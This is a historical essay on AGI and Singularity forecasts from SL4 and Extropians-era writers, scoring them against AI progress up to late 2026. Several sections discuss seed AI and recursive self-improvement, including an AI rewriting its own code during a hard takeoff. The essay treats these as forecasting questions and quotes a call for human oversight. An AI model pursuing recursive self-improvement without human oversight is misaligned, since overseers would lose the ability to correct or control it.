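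He was wrong, though, that Kurzweil expected progress to continue at the same pace. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings of about five months each, compared with the twelve to eighteen months that Moravec had used. In a summary of the book that a member reposted to the Extropians list in February 2001, Kurzweil had already argued that the rate of growth was itself growing. But he took this acceleration from past trends and made no adjustment for machines beginning to do the research, which was Yudkowsky's main point.

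Yudkowsky's argument from speed needs a qualification too. At a million to one, eleven years of thinking take about six minutes, but experiments and the building of chip factories would not speed up by the same factor. If thinking makes up a fraction *f* of the time that research takes, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/1,000,000),

which is always less than 1/(1 − *f*). If half the time goes on thinking, research at most doubles in speed, and Kurzweil's eleven years shrink to five and a half. If 90% does, they shrink to just over one. The first human-level AI might also think no faster than a person, because a computer only just powerful enough to match the brain would need the speed of its circuits to make up for having fewer of them at work. Yudkowsky was right that the gap should shrink, but the argument does not show that it disappears.

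### Whether a forecast discourages action

Yudkowsky also complained that Kurzweil's way of forecasting left no role for individual action. Arguing that people can make the Singularity come sooner or turn out better implies that it might otherwise come late or go wrong. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil saw that possibility as a weakness in the case for inevitability and so always argued against it. For example, Kurzweil defended building AI by copying the brain but never added that a general understanding of intelligence might produce AI sooner. Yudkowsky wanted him to urge students into relevant careers or spend some money on brain modelling.

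Kurzweil's answers in the chat partly support this. When a programmer asked how to help, he said that the Singularity would emerge from "many thousands of smaller advances" and that there was no single study of it, though he listed fields to work in, including brain research and software. Asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed his forecast, he said that technology trends had continued smoothly through the past century's wars and depressions. But he allowed that the future depended partly on what people did, since he accepted that a total disaster could stop these trends and called an unstoppable engineered pathogen a grave danger.

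A trend can also depend on everyone's combined work but hardly on any one person's, so Kurzweil could trust his curves without telling anybody to stop working. Yudkowsky objected to the forecast's effect on its audience, which has no bearing on whether the date is right, and he gave no evidence that readers had done less because of it. He judged Kurzweil's publicity "probably a net benefit", since interested people might search for the word and find SIAI. According to the press release that Fox forwarded, Kurzweil founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with the investor Peter Thiel and the philanthropy executive Tyler Emerson. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that Kurzweil's worldview ruled out activism.

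### From human-level AI to the Singularity

The gap between Kurzweil's two dates depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level, and SL4 members disagreed about this. On 23 June 2002, in the thread *Seed AI (was: How hard a Singularity?)*, Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI would master source code or human language first.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to understand code before human language. He wrote that an AI "lives right next to source code" and could quickly gain experience of it by experimenting. In his view, code doesn't refer to an outside world that the AI hasn't seen, and the AI could find its own solutions using its own concepts. To understand human language, it would have to handle ideas shaped by human senses that it might not have.

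Goertzel thought intelligent self-modification was the harder task. He argued that most people can speak a language but cannot program, because programming takes complex chains of inference that are rare in ordinary speech. He also expected an AI to learn methods of thought from people, much as mathematicians learn to prove theorems by reading other people's proofs. Most of those methods are not written down as rules, so the AI would learn them by working on problems with its teachers.

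In Goertzel's view, the AI would spend some time near human level, talking and learning, before it could greatly improve itself, while in Yudkowsky's it might already be rewriting itself by the time it could hold a conversation. Goertzel said that Yudkowsky's approach, if it worked, would leave a smaller gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence, and Yudkowsky agreed. But Goertzel thought the approach was very unlikely to work in the foreseeable future.

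Both arguments have gaps. What people find hard is a poor guide to what an AI will find hard, since people learn to speak as children and an AI might start with quite different abilities. Yudkowsky's experiments help only if the AI can tell which version of itself is more intelligent. A program can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but testing whether it improves judgement could take much longer.

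In May 2003, in a thread about SIAI's plans for safe AI, Goertzel divided the participants into two groups. One group thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, with a radical insight in AI design followed by rapid self-improvement. The other expected people to approach true AI gradually, which would leave time for government regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

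Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, was in the second group. He told SL4 that the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that the Singularity would follow years or even decades after them. He thought intelligent machines could take that long because AI researchers were making no real progress on connecting words to experience. A machine cannot reason intelligently about horses, he wrote, unless it connects the word "horse" to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He expected a further delay before the Singularity because even a superintelligent machine would need a great deal of experience to learn good judgement, as people do.

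| Who | When human-level AI or the Singularity would arrive | How fast the takeoff would be |
|---|---|---|
| Voss, 2006 | AGI in less than ten years | Months rather than years |
| Goertzel, 2003 and 2006 | Singularity in 2016, "if we really tried" | "Semi-hard" |
| Hibbard, 2003 | First intelligent machines perhaps decades away | Years or decades |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Drastic effects around the mid-2040s |

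Takeoff speed also determined how much a date mattered. Hibbard did not need one for his policy, because he wanted the government to regulate AI once machines showed real intelligence, and expected the public to demand regulation then. Someone who expected a hard takeoff could not count on that warning and would have to prepare before the first intelligent machine existed.

### McCarthy's refusal to give a date

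Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, described the event as a merger between human and machine intelligence. John McCarthy and the journalist Forrest Sawyer replied separately in *Ray Kurzweil: The Singularity* (2002). McCarthy agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionize society, but objected to Kurzweil's putting a date on it because it required fundamental conceptual advances, a view he had also expressed to Moravec. "Maybe we'll have it in five years, maybe it will take 500 years," he wrote, though he doubted it would take that long. Sawyer objected to Kurzweil's talk of destiny and said that people's decisions would shape the near future. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint on SL4 three months later.

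McCarthy also denied that progress was accelerating. He argued that railways, the telegraph, anaesthesia and electric light had changed life more in the nineteenth century than anything from the twentieth, and that people would find it harder to do without them for a month than without twentieth-century inventions. This counts against Kurzweil's claim about technology in general, but not against the narrower trend in the price of computing, on which he bases his date for brain-equivalent hardware.

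Even without a predicted date, some dates are less likely than others. Suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive in each doubling of the wait within McCarthy's range of five to 500 years. The chance that it arrives by 2008 is then about 4%, by 2029 about 37%, and by 2052 one half. The chance that it arrives between 2008 and 2015, the range Yudkowsky then thought likelier, is about 17%. McCarthy gave no such odds, and his doubt about the far end of his range would raise all these figures somewhat. On this reading, an early Singularity was possible, but nobody had grounds to call it probable.

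To defend a narrower range, a forecaster had to show that the missing ideas were few or had already been found. Voss said they had been found, and in 2001 Yudkowsky had believed that his own design supplied them. By the end of 2004, Yudkowsky had a rule against estimating the difficulty of unsolved problems, which put him close to McCarthy's view.

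## What happened, and how the forecasts were judged later

By December 2026, every year that Yudkowsky, Voss and Goertzel had named for AGI or the Singularity had passed. Nobody had built a seed AI by 2010 or by 2020. The later dates of Vinge, Kurzweil and Eder have not expired, and neither has a forecast by Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Legg wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out his beliefs as a probability distribution, the most likely year was still about 2025, but the chance he gave to the 2030s raised the average to 2028. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

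| Forecaster | Year and place | Central date | Range | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993, NASA-sponsored symposium | None | 2005–2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996, Extropians list | About 2025 | None | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 1997, Extropians list | 2008 | None | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2000, *The Plan to Singularity* | 2020, for AI if nobody speeds it up | None | Missed |
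| Yudkowsky | 2001, Extropians list | 2008 | Up to 2020 | Window closed |
| SIAI | 2001, its own forecast | 2008 or 2010, for its own AI | 2005–2020 | Window closed |
| Yudkowsky | 2002, Extropians list | 2008–2015 | 2005–2020 | Window closed |
| Kurzweil | 2002, online chat | 2029 for human-level AI, mid-2040s for the Singularity | None | Still open |
| Eder | 2003, SL4 | None | 2015–2030 | Still open |
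| Voss | 2006, Terasem's online journal | None | 2009–2012 for his own company, by 2016 for anyone | Window closed |
| Goertzel | 2006, talk | 2016, "if we really tried" | None | Missed |
| Legg | 2009, blog | 2025 (most likely), 2028 (average) | 2018–2036 | Still open |

Only Eder gave his date on SL4. Hibbard told the list in 2003 that the first intelligent machines could be decades away. He named no year, but he came closer than most people who did. Yudkowsky's earliest forecast, 2025, was also his least wrong. He reached it by a calculation he called totally implausible, and in 2001 he told Fehlinger that 2025 was late enough to ignore.

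Whether Legg's most likely year was wrong depends on what counts as human level, and he predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. By October it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Inventing such techniques is part of the mental work that people do, so AGI that can do the full range of that work had not arrived.

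### How the premises fared

Yudkowsky's dates around 2008 assumed that a small team could design a mind by hand and run it on modest hardware.

The hardware arrived roughly when forecast. In 2009 Legg cited a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards that performed about 10¹³ operations per second when multiplying matrices, the kind of work such cards do best. That matched the lower end of the estimate for a human-level mind from Yudkowsky's 200 Hz argument. Ten of these computers would have reached the upper end, which was also Moravec's figure for the brain. A small institute could have bought them, but nobody knew what program to run. Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms.

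The algorithms that people found were neural networks, which learn from huge amounts of data, and the learning takes far more computation than the old estimates allowed for. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020. On a machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, that would take

3 × 10²³ / 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 95 years,

and companies have since trained much larger models. Moravec and Yudkowsky had estimated the power needed to *run* a mind. That would be enough if somebody could write the mind out by hand.

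A small institute could not afford training on this scale. Todd puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, at $100 billion by July 2026. That is a thousand times the yearly sum with which Yudkowsky had hoped to reach the Singularity in 2005, though revenue is only a rough guide to research spending.

SIAI's early technical work assumed that people would write an AI's mind by hand. In 2001 SIAI sponsored a programming language called Flare, which it expected to use to solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel discusses Flare and a design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He says he knows of no promising later work that builds on the document, though he had only skimmed it. Still, the leading systems of 2026 get their abilities mainly from training, which the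 document did not anticipate as far as he could tell.

Yudkowsky continued to believe in small teams for years after he stopped giving dates. By 2005 he was writing that his newer theory might reduce the number of people a project needed, though they would have to be brilliant. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he described "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that a small team makes smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data. Garfinkel judges that Hanson's position fits the following decade better, though Hanson had not foreseen deep learning either.

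Legg came closest to predicting the method. He guessed that within ten years neural-network techniques would produce models that could do the job of the brain's cortex in an AGI. He also thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could be an important part of the design. In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of his time window when other people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that the ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted his sample was quite likely biased.

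Nobody had built Drexler's atom-by-atom nanotechnology factories by December 2026, sixteen years after the latest date Yudkowsky had thought likely. He had based his target dates of 2005 and 2010 on a deadline that turned out not to exist.

### AI's part in AI research

The idea behind seed AI, that AI would help build better AI faster, has held up better, although people still direct the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study of research at Anthropic, carried out between August and October 2026 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is a share of the extra speed, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

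The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that the work could hit a bottleneck, though METR had observed no bottleneck.

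OpenAI's figures show a larger change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used OpenAI's results for 13 models on the company's own code. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

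gw (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, gave a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. In that case the rate should drop again when OpenAI has caught up, whereas a speed-up caused by AI doing research could continue. Nine months of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", a process Yudkowsky had hoped for in his 1999 timetable.

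In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, whereas on SL4 a seed AI was supposed to do this work alone. The article's usage partly reconciles the two statements, because AI can help with all of these tasks and still shorten the whole process very little if the slowest steps depend on people.

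In 2002, Goertzel argued against Yudkowsky that AI would learn human language before it could intelligently modify itself, and his view has been more accurate. Language models learned from human writing, and they could hold a conversation years before they could do much AI research. Yudkowsky was right that AI would learn to code readily, but Owen and Bye's result suggests that inventing better AI is much harder than programming.

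### Predictions and lifetimes

The first well-known criticism of the dates concerned the people who made the predictions. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay published on The Technium around 2007, the writer Kevin Kelly revived an observation by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. In 1993 Maes had plotted the years in which people expected to be able to copy their minds into computers against the years in which they would turn seventy, and found that they matched. She did not keep the data, so Kelly collected Singularity predictions and birth dates himself. He proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the predictor's lifetime.

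Kelly's chart gave Yudkowsky's date as 2005. Critics on LessWrong replied that this was the low end of a range, which Yudkowsky later replaced with a broader one. They also objected that the chart gave Bostrom's date as 2004, although he had spread his probability across the whole century. These replies undermine the chart more than the law that forecasters tend to place the Singularity within their own lifetimes, since Yudkowsky could also expect to be alive in 2020.

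A worse problem for the law is that, by Kelly's own count, only half the predictors expected the Singularity before they died, even if they all lived to 100. The hope of living to see it also doesn't explain why a man of 21 would choose 2008, when by Maes's rule he should have said about 2049. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a test on a larger set of AI predictions. If people placed AI near the end of their own lives, older people would expect it much sooner, so age and the predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

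In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the lifetime theory. They used 257 predictions about AI, dating back to the 1950s, that SIAI researchers had collected. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala assigned each a single median date. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

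That is close to what Finney had told Yudkowsky in 1997, but several forecasters in SL4's circle did not follow the pattern. The date Yudkowsky gave in 2001 was seven years away, Goertzel's was ten years away, and Voss expected AGI in less than ten. All three were trying to build the AI and had a project to promote. Legg's date of 2025 was about 16 years away, the middle of Eder's range was about 20, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 27.

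A forecast that always stays 20 years away can be reasonable. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, like the decay of a radioactive atom, the expected wait never shrinks. But a forecaster who believed this would have to give a wide range of dates and explain why the chance stays constant. People who named a particular year for AI were claiming to know more than this about when it would arrive.

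Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish timelines from plans, which are predictions that a course of action will succeed if someone tries it. Yudkowsky's target dates were plans in this sense, but his 2002 range was a timeline that proved wrong.

### The dates as evidence about Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was publicly saying that the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone was virtually 100%. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people should defer to him on this no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel counted the predictions of nanotechnology by 2010 and of SIAI's AI by about 2010 as clear failures, and saw in them a tendency to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. He acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

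Yudkowsky was about 20 when he last revised the nanotechnology essay, so Garfinkel conceded that it might be unfair to bring it up. Garfinkel used the essay anyway, because Yudkowsky was already deeply involved in the subject and the belief closely resembled his later one about AI. Garfinkel also thought that people's habits of thought in their early twenties are some evidence of how they will think later.

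The other defence is that Yudkowsky had disowned the work. He asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel mentions a similar disavowal of everything Yudkowsky wrote before 2003, but remembered it as explaining why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about dangerous AI, not why his dates had been wrong.

A cut-off at the end of 2001 excludes the 2008 date and SIAI's forecast, but not the message of January 2002, in which he still thought 2008 to 2015 was the more likely range. A cut-off at 2003 also excludes that message. Neither excludes his belief that a small team with little computing power could succeed, which had made the early dates seem possible and which he still held in 2008.

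Even so, the dates are better evidence about his timing than about the danger. An AI that nobody can control would be no safer if it arrived in 2030 instead of 2008. The failed forecasts are relevant to the danger only as evidence of his general reliability, and the good predictions that Garfinkel left out would also count towards that. When Garfinkel published, he put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%, and after the discussion he added reflections on what he had got right and wrong.

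### Yudkowsky and other forecasters since 2008

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the method he had used at seventeen, which was to date AGI from biological quantities such as the brain's computing power. He called it "The Trick That Never Works" and took Moravec as an early example. He thought that naming particular years harms people's thinking, but acknowledged that his own behaviour implied a median estimate well before 2050. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives no year either.

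Several readers defended Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, quoted a passage in which Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to have it by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of major effects between those years, with wide error bars, a reading under which the forecast has not yet failed.

Shulman argued more broadly that computing power explained more of the progress in AI than the number of researchers did, because the computing power available had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, doubted that any amount of computing power would let old programs match new ones. Christiano's figures for computer chess support both of them. With modern software, the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship would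 have needed about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut its cost by a factor of well over 1,000. But the old software could hardly have reached the standard of 2015 on any machine. Hardware trends can therefore help with forecasting as long as people keep finding programs that can use the extra power, and in 2001 Yudkowsky had assumed that he already had one.

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake from his. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but it did so within two years of the survey. Todd himself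 had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, about a third of what it had reached by September.

Todd found that the main exception was AI company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Yudkowsky's error was larger. In January 2001 he expected the Singularity in about seven years, and it hasn't happened in nearly 26. Todd was also scoring forecasts of measurable steps over a short period, and people can underestimate those steps without being too pessimistic about the Singularity's date.

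*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Progress so far has been slower than that. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who also worked on the scenario, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before allowing for any help from AI. Without that further delay, the takeoff would fall within the ranges that Vinge, Eder and Legg gave.
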